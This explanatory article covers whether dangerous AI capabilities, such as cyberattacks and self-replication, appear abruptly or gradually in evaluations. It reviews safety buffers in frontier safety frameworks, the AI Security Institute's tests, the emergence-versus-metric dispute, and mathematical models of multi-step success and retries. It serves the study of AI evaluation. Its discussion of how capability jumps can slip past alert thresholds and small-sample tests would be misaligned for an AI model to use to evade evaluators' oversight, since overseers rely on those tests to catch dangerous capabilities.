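# Whether dangerous AI capabilities appear abruptly or gradually in evaluations

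## What abrupt and gradual mean when an AI capability is tested

A dangerous capability evaluation tests whether an AI model can do something that would help cause severe harm, such as attacking a computer network or copying itself to other computers without human help. AI companies, government institutes and non-profit groups run these tests on frontier models, the most capable models of their day. Since 2022 researchers have disagreed about how test results change as models grow stronger. Some abilities seem to be missing from a whole series of models and then appear in the next one, while others improve a little with each model. Researchers also dispute how many of the sudden appearances are real and how many are caused by the way the tests are scored.

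Developers have time to prepare safeguards if a capability's test scores rise gradually, but not if the capability appears abruptly between two models. Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) defines critical capability levels, at which a model without safeguards could pose a heightened risk of severe harm, and sets alert thresholds meant to flag an approaching level before the next full assessment. The gap between the threshold and the level is a safety buffer, which works as long as models' gains from one assessment to the next are smaller than the buffer. Google says it may test more often or move the thresholds if progress outruns the buffer, but it would first have to detect the faster progress. Safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system is safe, have a similar weakness. According to *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (2024),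 they often assume that evaluators will observe weaker precursor capabilities before the dangerous ones develop.

Much of the public evidence on cyber-offense, autonomous work and self-replication comes from the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that has tested more than 30 frontier systems and describes its tests in the *Frontier AI Trends Report*. In the cyber tasks, a model must find and exploit weaknesses in software at four levels of difficulty, from novice to expert. An apprentice-level task requires less than a year of human experience, and an expert-level task typically requires more than ten. The institute also uses cyber ranges, which are simulated networks where the model attempts a complete multi-step attack. The autonomy tests consist of software and research tasks, and the testers rate many of these tasks by how long a human expert would need. The self-replication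 tests cover parts of the process: passing financial services' identity checks, buying computing power, copying a model onto it, and keeping access to it. METR, a research non-profit, measures autonomy on software tasks, and companies test their own models. In the United States, a centre at the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) is drafting guidance on evaluation. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* describes consistent practices as "only beginning to emerge", so two testers' scores may differ only because their methods do.

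### Training and testing a model

A language model is a large network of numerical weights (parameters) that assigns a probability to each possible next token, which is a word or a piece of one. Training starts from random weights and gradually adjusts them over many examples to improve the predictions. The random starting point is called the seed. Runs that differ only in seed show how much of a result is due to chance, and chance can matter a great deal. *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?* (Havlík, 2025) cites an experiment in which changing a single starting weight by one ten-billionth had as much effect as redrawing all the weights. Developers save copies of the model, called checkpoints, during training.

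Scale is the size of the training effort, measured in parameters, data or computation. Pretraining loss is the model's average error in predicting text, so lower is better. If the model gave probability *p* to the token that came next, its error on that token is −log *p*. Loss falls predictably as scale increases. *Predictability and Surprise in Large Generative Models* (Ganguli, Hernandez and colleagues, 2022) describes the relationship as a straight line on a graph with two logarithmic axes, with tiny deviations over several orders of magnitude. Scores on particular tasks change less predictably with scale.

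A metric is the rule that turns a model's outputs into a score. Suppose the question is 348 + 271 and the model writes 618. All-or-nothing scoring gives zero, because the correct answer is 619. Partial-credit scoring might give two thirds, because two of the three digits are correct, or it might base the score on the probability the model assigned to 619 instead of on the written answer.

Agentic tests, in which a model acts in repeated steps, add two more settings. These are the scaffold, which is the software that gives the model tools and lets it keep going, and the token budget, which is the amount of text it may read and write in one attempt. In its 2026 update *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, the AI Security Institute caps its short cyber tasks at 2.5 million tokens to keep models comparable over time, but allows up to 100 million on its cyber ranges. Even under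 the cap, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview solved the six longest of the short tasks on every attempt. That is close to saturation, where the best models score so high that a test no longer separates them and progress can appear to have stopped.

### The claim of 2022

Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022) started the current dispute with *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*. They called an ability emergent if it is "not present in smaller models but is present in larger models", and concluded that nobody could have predicted it by extrapolating from the smaller ones. Their evidence was the same kind of graph for many tasks. The horizontal axis shows scale, usually as the number of arithmetic operations used in training. It is logarithmic, so each equal step multiplies the total by the same factor. The vertical axis shows the score. For an emergent ability, the line stays flat at zero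 or at the level of guessing, then turns upward past some scale.

Arithmetic is the standard example of an abrupt gain. On a test that mixed three-digit addition and subtraction with two-digit multiplication, the scores of OpenAI's GPT-3 models stayed near zero as training computation increased by several orders of magnitude, then rose sharply at about 2 × 10²² operations, in the model with 13 billion parameters. The scores of Google's LaMDA models did not rise sharply until 10²³ operations and 68 billion parameters, so the threshold evidently depends on the model family as well as the ability.

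On the narrower test of three-digit addition, Ganguli and colleagues report that GPT-3 models with fewer than 6 billion parameters were right less than 1% of the time, the 13-billion model 8% and the 175-billion model 80%. They call the result a "hockey stick". The rise looks this sharp partly because model size is plotted on a logarithmic axis. Accuracy rose by roughly one percentage point per billion parameters between about 6 and 13 billion, and by less than half a point per billion between 13 and 175 billion, so on a linear axis the last section of the curve is less steep than the one before it. Developers enlarge models by multiples, which is a good reason to prefer the logarithmic axis, but whether the rise counts as sharp depends on that choice.

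Wei and colleagues themselves noted that a metric requiring an exact match could disguise steady improvement as a jump, and they checked the probabilities behind the scores on six tasks. In all six, the loss on the right answers was already improving in small models whose scores were flat. They did not think this explained the jumps away, because several tasks still turned upward under metrics that give partial credit, and the loss could not be used to predict the scale at which the score would rise. They also found 14 tasks on which PaLM, a later Google model with 62 billion parameters, beat chance where the 175-billion GPT-3 and a 137-billion LaMDA had not, so the threshold did not depend on size alone. In 2023 Schaeffer and colleagues developed the point about metrics into a general objection, and *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) still presents the suddenness as contested.

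Part of the disagreement is over the word "emergence". In *Large Language Models and Emergence*, Krakauer, Krakauer and Mitchell (2025) object that in complexity science the word means that a system can now be described in a new, simpler way, as when a fluid can be described without tracking each molecule. This change does not have to be abrupt. In the literature on AI tests, however, Wei and colleagues' definition remains the usual one.

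### Sharp, unforeseen, or large between releases

The 2022 definition combines two criteria, the shape of a rise and whether anyone could have predicted it. Discussions of safety often add a third, the size of the change from one released model to the next. The same result can count as abrupt by one of these criteria and gradual by another.

How abruptly a capability seems to appear depends partly on the metric. *Scaling Laws for Autoregressive Generative Modeling* (2020) describes a small example in which researchers asked models from the GPT-3 family to name the first and second presidents of the United States. Tiny models gave neither correct answer any significant probability. Larger ones gave most of the probability to George Washington for both questions, and only still larger ones got both right. The result for the second president switches from wrong to right if only the top answer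 is scored, but the loss on the correct answer improved smoothly with model size.

The 2025 survey *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* discusses whether an ability should still count as emergent if it appears suddenly under a binary metric but improves continuously under a finer one. For dangerous capabilities, it seems more useful to ask which metric better tracks the harm. An attack that fails at its last step may gain the attacker nothing, so a binary metric can reflect the danger more closely, but a finer metric that gives partial credit is better for early warning.

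Whether a rise in capability was predictable depends on who was predicting and from what data. An abrupt change can be predictable, as when water freezes at a known temperature. Flat scores can mislead. GPT-3 did no better than chance on Word in Context, a test of whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences, and its developers suggested that the architecture or training objective might be to blame. PaLM later beat chance at 540 billion parameters without the architectural changes they had proposed. Ganguli and colleagues compare the problem to weather forecasting. Seasonal averages are easier to forecast than the weather on a given day, and a single task is likewise a small part of what a model does.

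The size of the change between releases depends on how large a step the developer takes and how often anyone tests. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020), the paper that introduced GPT-3, reported all the model sizes together, so the leap in addition from 8% to 80% was between its two largest models, not between releases. With no model between those two, the data cannot show whether accuracy climbed steadily across the gap or rose sharply somewhere inside it. If OpenAI had released the two models a year apart, users would have seen the same 72-point change in either case. The change between releases matters most directly for a safety buffer like Google's, because even a perfectly smooth curve gives no protection if the next model is far enough along it.

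### Scale, training time and release date

Researchers plot capability against three different horizontal axes, and a rise that is sharp on one can be smooth on another.

*Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* (Baherwani, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reports tests on Pythia, a family of small open models with many saved checkpoints. The tests covered five sizes, from 14 million to 410 million parameters, with ten seeds each. In one task the model sees a count from 1 to 9 and then a second count that stops at 8, and should supply the 9. Within a single run, the probability of the right token stays very small for a long stretch and then jumps between one checkpoint and the next. All-or-nothing scoring cannot explain the jump, because the measure is a probability. The point in training when the jump occurs varies a good deal with the seed, and some of the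 smaller models never learn the task. But the jump comes earlier on average in larger models, and all ten runs succeed at each of the two largest sizes. These are single-question tests on models far smaller than frontier models, so they show that learning can be abrupt within a run while its average timing improves steadily with model size, but not how common this is.

The same randomness can distort a graph of performance against scale. In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025) found that training runs of the same size that differ only in their random seed may split into those that succeed at a task and those that fail, while the odds of success change continuously as models grow. A graph with one run per size may therefore show a smooth trend or an apparent breakthrough, depending on the seeds. Each point in Wei and colleagues' graphs is a single model,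 and few developers would pay to train a frontier model ten times to estimate the odds.

Most dangerous capability results are plotted against release date, which is the hardest axis to interpret. The AI Security Institute plots the best score achieved so far, so its lines stay level until a better model arrives and then go straight up. Every rise therefore looks like a step, and only the height and spacing of the steps are informative. Release date also combines the effects of more computation, better data, better scaffolds and new training methods. Averaging over tasks has the opposite effect on the shape of the line, because an average can rise gradually even if models master each task all at once. The institute's best success rate on 11 self-replication tasks is such an average, and it rose from under 5% in early 2023 to over 60% by summer 2025.

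Jumps can also occur without a new model release. In 2026 the AI Security Institute tested a newer checkpoint of Claude Mythos Preview, which completed a simulated attack in 3 of 10 attempts. No model had finished that attack before. A chart with one point per named model would not show this change.

The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), which more than 100 experts helped to produce, says that specific capabilities can emerge unpredictably even while overall performance improves steadily. Researchers disagree about how unpredictable these leaps are, and they cannot yet tell whether new forecasting methods will help. Planners therefore have difficulty knowing when a system will suddenly acquire a strategically important ability. The report's example is a jump in models' ability to add large numbers when people prompted them to work step by step.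 That jump lies on none of the three axes, because it came from a change in the prompt. Scale was still involved, because in the experiments that Wei and colleagues surveyed, step-by-step prompting beat ordinary prompting only for models trained with more than about 10²³ operations.

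## Mathematical models linking steady improvement to sudden success

An AI model attempting a 32-step cyberattack can go from almost never finishing to usually finishing when its success rate on each step rises only slightly. Suppose each step succeeds independently with probability *p* and a single failure ends the attempt. The attack then succeeds with probability *p*³². A finer score is the average number of steps completed before the first failure. It equals *p* + *p*² + … + *p*³², because an attempt gets through the first *i* steps with probability *pⁱ*.

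| Success rate per step | Chance of completing all 32 steps | Average steps completed |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 0.08% | 4.0 |
| 90% | 3.4% | 8.7 |
| 95% | 19% | 15.3 |
| 98% | 52% | 23.3 |
| 99% | 72% | 27.2 |

The completion rate stays near zero between 80% and 90%, even though the average number of steps more than doubles. It then rises by almost 50 points between 90% and 98%, with little warning for anyone who had watched only that score.

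How steeply the completion rate appears to rise depends on what the horizontal axis measures. Suppose each new generation of models halves the error rate per step. With each halving, the completion rate becomes roughly the square root of its previous value, so 0.1% rises to 3%, then 18%, 42% and 65%. This rise takes about the same number of generations for a chain of 32 steps as for one of 3,200, but the longer chain needs a much lower error rate before the rise begins.

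The formula can also be solved for the longest task a model can complete at a chosen success rate, *s*. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun et al., 2025) derives this length as ln(*s*)/ln(*p*). At *s* = 50%, a model with 90% accuracy per step can complete about 7 steps, one with 99% can complete 69, and one with 99.9% can complete 693. For the length to double repeatedly from 1 step to 32, step accuracy must rise from 50% to 71%, 84%, 92%, 96% and then 98%. Each doubling requires a smaller gain in accuracy than the one before, so progress on a single-step test can slow while the length of feasible tasks grows exponentially.

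In *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023), Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo used the same formula to argue that emergent abilities come from the choice of metric. They replaced the number of steps with the length of the answer. If the loss per token falls smoothly as models grow, the probability *p* of getting a token right rises smoothly too. Exact-match accuracy on an answer of *L* tokens is *p* to the power *L*, whereas the average number of wrong tokens is *L*(1 − *p*), which falls linearly as *p* rises. For a five-token answer, raising *p* from 50% to 80% and then 90% lifts exact-match accuracy from 3% to 33% and then 59%, while the average number of wrong tokens falls from 2.5 to 1 and then 0.5. The researchers concede in a footnote that tokens are not independent, but they keep the approximation because its curves resemble the published ones, including GPT-3's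 on arithmetic.

### Unequal and dependent steps

Sinha and colleagues also tested the assumption of constant accuracy. They gave models a dictionary that paired common words with numbers, then named one word per turn and asked for the running total, so the task required no planning or outside knowledge. All but the smallest models were almost perfect on the first step, but even for the best model in this experiment, Qwen3-32B, the chance of an error-free run fell below 50% within 15 turns. With a constant accuracy of 99% per step, that would have taken 69 turns.

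The models' own earlier mistakes caused part of the decline in accuracy per turn. When the researchers planted wrong answers in the conversation history, later answers got worse, and larger models were no less susceptible. Qwen3 models trained to reason before answering did not show the effect. This effect cannot explain why error-free runs became rare, because it begins only after a mistake, but it does lower partial-credit scores and probably the chance of recovering.

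*Beyond pass@1* (2026) reports that agents' reliability falls faster with task length than it would if errors were independent, and infers that errors are positively correlated across steps. That inference looks doubtful, because positive correlation alone would make agents succeed at long tasks more often. If the error rate is 10% at every step, 3% of runs finish a 32-step task without error when errors are independent, but 90% do when all the errors fall in the same tenth of runs. For success to fall faster than it would with independent errors, the later steps have to be harder, or the model has to get worse as it goes.

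Steps also differ in importance. *Beyond Exponential Decay* (2025) divides a model's output into a few key tokens with a high error rate and many others with a very low one, then multiplies the chances that each group is entirely correct. If 5 of 100 tokens are key tokens with a 10% error rate and the rest have a 0.1% error rate, the whole output is correct 54% of the time. Doubling the length without adding key tokens lowers this only to 49%, whereas under a uniform 1% error rate it would fall from 37% to 13%. The number of difficult decisions in an attack may therefore predict success better than the number of steps.

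For a dangerous capability that needs many steps, the equal-step model predicts that partial-credit scores will give ample warning, because the average number of steps completed rises long before any run finishes the task. The model also predicts that every step stops the same share of the runs that reach it. If most runs stop at the same step, the model is wrong for that task, and extrapolating from the average could mislead.

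### Ord's half-life model

Many tasks do not divide neatly into steps. In *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, Ord (2025) used time instead, drawing on METR's tests on 170 tasks in software, cybersecurity, machine learning and general reasoning. METR measures a task's length by how long a human needs to complete it, and estimates each model's time horizon, the task length at which the model succeeds at a stated rate, such as 50%. Ord proposed that an agent has a constant chance of failing in each minute of human working time. Under this model, the agent's success rate falls exponentially as tasks get longer, and the 50% time horizon is its half-life.

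Under this model, doubling a task's length squares the success rate, so an agent with a 50% chance of completing a one-day task has a 25% chance of completing a two-day task. The 80% horizon should be 0.32 times the 50% horizon, and the 99% horizon should be about a seventieth of the 50% horizon. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best model at the time, METR estimated an 80% horizon of 15 minutes and a 50% horizon of 59 minutes. Ord considered the resulting ratio of 0.25 to be within the margin of error.

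METR had found that horizons doubled every seven months, and Ord pointed out that a failure rate halving every seven months would produce exactly this trend. Under the model, success on a fixed task would then rise from 1% to 50% in about 19 months and from 50% to 90% in another 19. Even a developer who tested only one AI model a year would get three or four results during those roughly 38 months. A shorter doubling time would shorten the rise proportionally.

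Ord noticed at once that a constant failure rate did not fit people. In METR's data, humans succeeded about 50% of the time on tasks of an hour and a half. A constant failure rate implied about 6% at 12 hours, but humans were still above 20%. In February 2026, in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, Ord abandoned the constant rate for AI agents too. A reanalysis had fitted METR's data with a Weibull curve, exp(−(*t*/*s*)*ᵏ*), where *t* is the task's length and *s* sets the time scale. The failure rate is constant if *k* is 1 and falls during the task if *k* is lower. The fitted *k* was below 1 for every AI model, typically near 0.6, and about 0.37 for humans.

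The models' predictions differ widely for tasks much longer or shorter than the 50% horizon. On a task eight times as long as that horizon, a constant failure rate gives 0.4% success, *k* = 0.6 gives 9%, and *k* = 0.37 gives 22%. An evaluator who used the half-life model to rule out very long autonomous attacks would therefore be too confident. On short tasks, the half-life model overstates reliability. For an agent with a one-hour 50% horizon, the longest task it can do with 99% reliability is 52 seconds under the half-life model but 3 seconds at *k* = 0.6. The log-logistic curve that METR uses fits slightly better than the Weibull and puts the 99% horizon 20 times higher, so Ord considers the 99% horizon deeply uncertain.

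Even the finding that the failure rate falls may come from averaging over tasks. Suppose half the tasks have a half-life of 10 minutes and the other half 160 minutes. Success is 45% on 40-minute tasks and 36% on 80-minute tasks, where the squaring rule predicts 20%. The failure rate seems to fall with length only because most runs on the harder kind of task have already failed. Ord raised this possibility in a footnote in 2025, and Zhao (2026) proved in *Within-task hazards of AI agents* that it is general. Even a precisely measured log-logistic or Weibull curve of success against task length is compatible with a failure rate that rises within each task.

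Repeated runs of the same task can help test whether the failure rate is constant. If it is, succeeding twice at a 30-minute task is as likely as succeeding once at a 60-minute task of the same kind. If the rate falls as the task goes on, succeeding twice at the shorter task is less likely, because the agent has to get through the riskier early part twice. Zhao made this comparison with METR's data. In one data release, the results for the five frontier models are evidence against a falling rate, but in another the result depends on the source of the human times. The method assumes that runs from separate batches are independent and that difficulty does not vary systematically with length, and the data cannot confirm either assumption. Zhao adds that the same result could appear if human time were only a loose measure of difficulty. The half-life model therefore remains a reasonable baseline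 for tasks near the 50% horizon, and a better test would observe the same task at several lengths.

### Recovery and repeated attempts

All these calculations change if an agent can correct its errors. If a step succeeds 90% of the time, and the agent notices every failure and can try once more with the same odds, the step's success rate rises to 99%. The completion rate for the 32-step chain rises from 3% to 72%. If the agent notices only half its failures, the step succeeds 94.5% of the time and the chain 16%. Better error-checking in the scaffold could therefore make the completion rate jump without any change in the model.

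The independence assumption fails when an agent can recover from mistakes, because the effect of an early mistake depends on what the agent does later. The relevant quantity is the rate of errors that the agent never repairs. Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, used Claude to annotate 95 failed runs of multi-agent systems. The median fault occurred 18% of the way through the run. In 72% of the runs, evidence against the error appeared before the end, and in 88% of those no agent acted on it. Something flagged a problem in 31% of the runs, but no response removed the fault. These results show that many failed runs contained the information needed to save them, but not how often agents recover, because the sample includes only failures.

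*BioAgent* (2026) tests an agent that carries out laboratory protocols, with and without recovery. On a protocol of 31 operations, 20 of 40 runs without recovery completed the first 24 operations, compared with 30 of 40 runs with it. By the chain formula, recovery raised the success rate per operation from about 97% to 99%. At the higher rate, about 28 runs should have completed all 31 operations, but only 24 did, and 3 of those failed the final checks. The last operations may have been harder.

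An attacker can also start again from the beginning. If one attempt succeeds with probability *q*, at least one of *k* independent attempts succeeds with probability 1 − (1 − *q*)*ᵏ*. A 1% chance becomes 10% after 10 attempts, 63% after 100 and 95% after 300. The same formula applies to alternative routes to a goal if they fail independently, but a second route doesn't help if both require a skill the model lacks. The attacker also needs to recognise a success and be able to keep trying after failures, and an intrusion that sets off an alarm may close the route permanently.

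When an attacker can retry, the chance of completing a multi-step attack starts to rise at a lower per-step reliability and rises more steeply. If each step of the 32-step attack is 80% reliable, the chance of at least one success is 0.08% with one attempt and 1.6% with 20. At 90% reliability, the chances are 3% and 50%, and at 95% they are 19% and 99%. A test that allows only one attempt could therefore indicate a very low risk when an attacker who makes 20 attempts has a 50% chance of success.

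Averaging over many tasks has the opposite effect. Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?*, analysed repeated attempts by Pythia models at 128 mathematics problems. On each problem the failure rate fell exponentially with more attempts, as the formula predicts, but the average over problems fell much more slowly because a few problems had tiny success rates. For example, if the tasks' success rates are spread evenly between 0 and 100%, the average failure rate after *k* attempts is 1/(*k* + 1). After 9 attempts it is still 10%, compared with 0.2% for a single task with a 50% success rate. *More Bang for the Buck* (2026) derives the general rule that if the distribution of success rates follows a power law near zero, the average failure rate follows a power law in the number of attempts.

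When a tester reports the benefit of retries as an average over a suite, the gradual curve may hide individual tasks on which a model goes from probable failure to near-certain success within a few more attempts. The retry formula fails if a model gives the same result every time. Zhao cites a finding that every run had the same result in 83% of the sets of repeated runs in METR's data, compared with about 60% expected if runs were independent, so extra attempts at those tasks probably help less than the formula implies.

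### Rare successes in small samples

A model with a true success rate of 0.1% has about a 90% chance of failing all 100 of 100 attempts, since 0.999¹⁰⁰ is about 0.90. To have a 95% chance of seeing at least one success, a tester would need about 3,000 attempts. Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo likewise point out that a test with *n* questions cannot register an accuracy between zero and 1/*n*, so small models may seem to lack an ability they have to a slight degree.

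This and the chain formula are together enough to produce the flat line and sudden turn of the 2022 graphs. At 80% reliability per step, 100 attempts at the 32-step attack will probably all fail, and the chart shows zero. At 90%, at least one will almost certainly succeed. The real chance of success has risen about fortyfold, but on the chart the ability seems to appear suddenly.

Long agentic tests are expensive, and testers may run them only ten times. Zero successes in ten attempts is consistent, at the usual 95% confidence level, with a true success rate as high as 26%. If an older model then finishes an attack in none of ten attempts and a newer one in three, the result suggests progress but does not establish it, let alone a jump. Even if the two models were equally good, three successes in twenty runs would all belong to the newer model about 11% of the time. More attempts would settle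 both questions. If the older model still scored zero over thousands of runs and the newer one scored 30%, small samples could not explain the difference.

Partial-credit scores need fewer attempts because every run contributes information. But if no run gets beyond step 12, the score doesn't cover steps 13 to 32, and extrapolating to the whole attack means assuming that those steps are like the first 12.

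### Abrupt skills under a smooth average

In the models described so far, the underlying improvement is smooth and the score makes it look sudden. *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling* (Michaud, Liu and colleagues, 2023) describes the reverse, in which sudden gains in individual skills add up to smooth overall improvement. The paper assumes that a model learns separate skills or pieces of knowledge, called quanta, that it either has a given quantum or lacks it, and that training teaches the most useful quanta first. It also assumes that how often the *k*-th quantum is needed to predict text follows a power law, proportional to *k*^−(α+1), where α is a positive constant. If each quantum lowers the loss by the same amount wherever it applies, the loss above its minimum is approximately proportional to *n*^−α once the model has learned *n* quanta. This is the smooth scaling law that researchers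 observe.

If α = 1, the first skill applies to 61% of the text, the second to 15%, the third to 7%, and the twentieth to 0.15%. Suppose the loss is 1 on text that needs a skill the model lacks and 0 on text that needs a skill it has. The average loss is then 0.058 after 10 skills, 0.030 after 20 and 0.015 after 40. It roughly halves each time the number of skills doubles, so a graph of it looks smooth. When the model learns the twentieth skill, the loss on the text that needs it drops from 1 to 0 at once, but the average loss falls only from 0.0312 to 0.0297, too small a change to notice.

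Michaud and colleagues built an artificial task to show that this can happen in a real network. It had 500 subtasks, each of which required determining whether the sum of three particular bits in a string was odd or even. Some subtasks came up far more often than others. Networks learned each one abruptly, roughly from most to least frequent, while the average loss fell along a smooth power law. The researchers had built the separate skills into the data, so the experiment shows that the mechanism is possible but doesn't establish that language models work this way.

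The evidence from language models is weaker. In the Pythia models, the loss on some tokens dropped sharply at one model size, but on most tokens it fell gradually over several sizes. Michaud and colleagues interpret the gradual cases as tokens that depend on many quanta. They acknowledge that a smooth underlying process might be the simpler explanation, and that with one training run per size, some of the sharp drops could be noise. They also grouped tokens by the parts of the network that seemed to produce them. The group sizes followed a power law with an exponent of about −1.24. The theory predicted −1.08, but the uncertainty was at least 0.2, so the agreement is not a strong test. Many runs at each size would be more informative. If a token's loss declined gradually within every run, its skill would not be a single quantum.

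For a dangerous capability that needs several skills at once, the quantization model predicts that a language model will not fully succeed until it has learned the rarest of them. If an attack requires the fifth, twelfth and twentieth skills in the example, the language model fails until it learns the twentieth, and the change is not visible in the pretraining loss. A score that counted the three skills separately would rise in three steps. The timing could still be predictable. Michaud and colleagues suggest forecasting when a skill will appear from how often it would help with the training text, though nobody has a good way to estimate this for something like lateral movement through a network. Deliberate training on a skill would also cause the model to learn it earlier.

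How quickly an AI system learns new skills is also uncertain. In the quantization model with α = 1, learning 40 skills takes four times as many training steps as learning 20. *Physics of Skill Learning* (2025) proposes a "Domino" model, in which the number of skills grows in proportion to training steps, so learning 40 skills takes twice as many steps as learning 20. The paper notes that the quantization model usually underestimates how fast the loss falls during training, but does not claim that the Domino model fully describes scaling either.

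A chain with one missing skill combines the two kinds of mathematical model. Suppose an attack needs eleven skills, and an AI model is 95% reliable at ten of them and 2% reliable at the other, so it completes the attack 1.2% of the time. If its successor reaches 95% on the weak skill and is otherwise unchanged, the completion rate rises to 57%, while the average over separate tests of the eleven skills rises only from 87% to 95%. Evaluators could have identified the obstacle in advance from the lowest of the eleven scores. Partial credit on the full attack might not have revealed it, because that score depends on where the weak skill comes in the sequence. If it comes first, nearly every attempt scores zero, and if it comes last, 60% of attempts reach it.

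## Reanalyses of published benchmark scores: the dispute over metrics

The chain formula shows how a metric can turn steady improvement into an apparent jump, but not that this happened in the 2022 graphs. Schaeffer and colleagues looked for direct evidence by scoring the same GPT-3 answers under two metrics, checking which metrics had produced the published jumps, and deliberately creating jumps in image models. Their work won an outstanding paper award at NeurIPS 2023, a leading machine learning conference.

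### Rescoring GPT-3 and LaMDA

The researchers tested the four GPT-3 models that OpenAI offered through its public interface in March 2023, which had 350 million, 1.3 billion, 6.7 billion and 175 billion parameters. Each model multiplied pairs of two-digit numbers and added pairs of four-digit numbers, with two worked examples in each prompt. Under all-or-nothing scoring, accuracy on answers of four or five digits rose abruptly with model size. The researchers then rescored the same answers by token edit distance, the number of tokens one would have to add, delete or replace to correct the answer, and found that performance improved gradually with model size.

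Another analysis kept all-or-nothing scoring but added newly generated questions. On the larger test set, even the smallest model scored above chance, and accuracy fell roughly geometrically with answer length, as the chain formula predicts. The smaller models therefore had a low but nonzero success rate that the original test was too short to detect. But the largest model was 26 times the size of the next largest, so neither metric could have revealed a steeper rise between those two sizes.

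For other model families, the researchers mostly had to rely on published scores. They used BIG-bench, a public collection of at least 220 tasks, and a measure called the emergence score, which divides the full range of a family's scores by the typical change from one model size to the next. If five models score 10, 20, 30, 40 and 50, the emergence score is 4. If they score 10, 11, 12, 13 and 50, it is 40. Of the 39 preferred metrics in BIG-bench, at most 5 showed possible emergence on any task. Similarly, the abilities on a list of emergent abilities that Wei had compiled by hand appeared under only 4 of the 39 metrics. Two of those metrics, exact string match and multiple-choice grade, accounted for more than 92% of the listed abilities. Multiple-choice grade is 1 if the model assigns the right option the highest probability and 0 otherwise.

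The 92% would mean less if BIG-bench used those two metrics for most of its tasks anyway. Changing only the metric, while keeping the task and the model fixed, is more informative. The researchers could do this for Google's LaMDA because BIG-bench included its outputs. When they rescored tasks on which LaMDA's multiple-choice grade had jumped, using the Brier score (the squared difference between the probabilities a model gives and the true answer), the jumps disappeared.

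Chance may also have produced some of the recorded jumps. The researchers count at least 220 tasks, about 40 metrics and about 10 model families. They put the number of task, metric and model family combinations at around a million, although their figures multiply to 88,000. Even with the lower total, if one combination in a thousand looked like a jump by luck, there would be 88 false jumps.

### Jumps made on purpose

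Researchers had not reported sudden abilities in image models, so Schaeffer and colleagues tried to create some by changing the metric. They trained small networks to compress and reconstruct photographs. The average error fell smoothly as the networks grew. But when the researchers counted only the images whose error was below a fixed cutoff, the ability to reconstruct images seemed to appear suddenly in the larger networks. They got similar results with networks that classified handwritten characters and digits when they counted a success only if the network classified every image in a set correctly.

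These experiments show that a metric alone can create a jump, but they cannot show that a metric caused any particular jump in a language model. The rescoring of GPT-3 and LaMDA is therefore the more important evidence.

The researchers' conclusion is narrower than their title, which asks whether emergent abilities are a mirage. They state that language models may well have abilities that emerge abruptly, and that only some of the published examples appear to result from how the scores were analyzed. PaLM and two other large models with claimed emergent abilities were private at the time, so the researchers could not rescore the models' answers.

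### Wei's defence of hard metrics

Wei replied in *Common arguments regarding emergent abilities* that the all-or-nothing metric is often the one people care about. Someone who asks for 15 + 23 wants 38. An answer of 37 is closer than −2.591, but Wei thought partial credit for it would be arbitrary and of little use. Miranda, one of Schaeffer's co-authors, defended partial credit in a 2024 interview. School exams give it to a pupil who forgets to carry a one, because a single slip does not mean that the pupil cannot do arithmetic. Miranda suggested looking for metrics that are close to what people want but less prone to sudden jumps.

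The disagreement is smaller than it looks, because Wei agreed that a smooth metric would be very valuable if it could predict the all-or-nothing score. But Wei had seen no substantial evidence that any metric could, and in the 2022 paper the loss on correct answers did not predict when accuracy would rise.

Wei also pointed to tasks where performance still jumped under softer metrics. On a task that involved transcribing words into the phonetic alphabet, the loss had a large kink, and several BIG-bench metrics that give partial credit rose sharply at the same model size as the all-or-nothing ones. Schaeffer and colleagues' survey shows only that such cases are uncommon, so it does not rebut them. But some of the kinks could be due to the random seed, since each point was a single training run.

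Another argument was that the rise might look smooth if developers trained models at every intermediate size. Wei thought this was probably true but irrelevant, because nobody could have predicted the rise by extrapolating from the flat part of the curve. On some tasks, scores fell over several model sizes before rising sharply, and Wei doubted that any other metric would make those curves predictable.

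*U-shaped and Inverted-U Scaling behind Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2024) offers a partial explanation of such curves. It groups the questions in six datasets by difficulty and scores them with a continuous metric. As models grew, they got worse at the hardest questions before getting better. On the easiest questions they improved, then got worse, then improved steadily. When testers average the two groups, these opposite trends can cancel out and leave a flat line, even if the testers change the metric.

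### Thresholds in pretraining loss

In *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024), Du, Zeng and colleagues found jumps in scores that remained when they used continuous metrics. They trained more than 30 models, with 300 million to 32 billion parameters, on the same mixture of English and Chinese text. They plotted scores on 12 tests against pretraining loss instead of model size. Models with the same loss had about the same scores, whatever their size.

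On eight of the tests, scores improved steadily as the loss fell. On the other four, the models did no better than chance until their loss fell to about 2.2, and then they began to improve. These four were MMLU (exam questions in English), C-Eval (exam questions in Chinese), and the English and Chinese versions of GSM8K (math word problems).

To test whether all-or-nothing scoring was the cause, Du and colleagues rescored the exam questions by the probability of the right answer and by the Brier score. The probability started to improve only when the loss reached the same threshold. The Brier score improved earlier, but they argue that this was not real progress. A model that ignores the question and always gives option A a probability of 100% has an average Brier score of 1.5 over many four-option questions, where lower is better. If it gives every option 25% instead, its score falls to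 0.75, which is the score for guessing. The model has halved its error by becoming less confident, without learning anything about the questions.

Du and colleagues applied this reasoning to four tasks on which LaMDA's jumps had disappeared. They assumed that Schaeffer and colleagues had divided the Brier score by the number of options, because the published values were otherwise too low. Under that assumption, guessing would score 0.25 on the two tasks with two options, 0.1875 on the task with four and 0.16 on the task with five. Only the largest LaMDA model did better than guessing. If the assumption is right, most of the smooth improvement was among models still no better than guessing.

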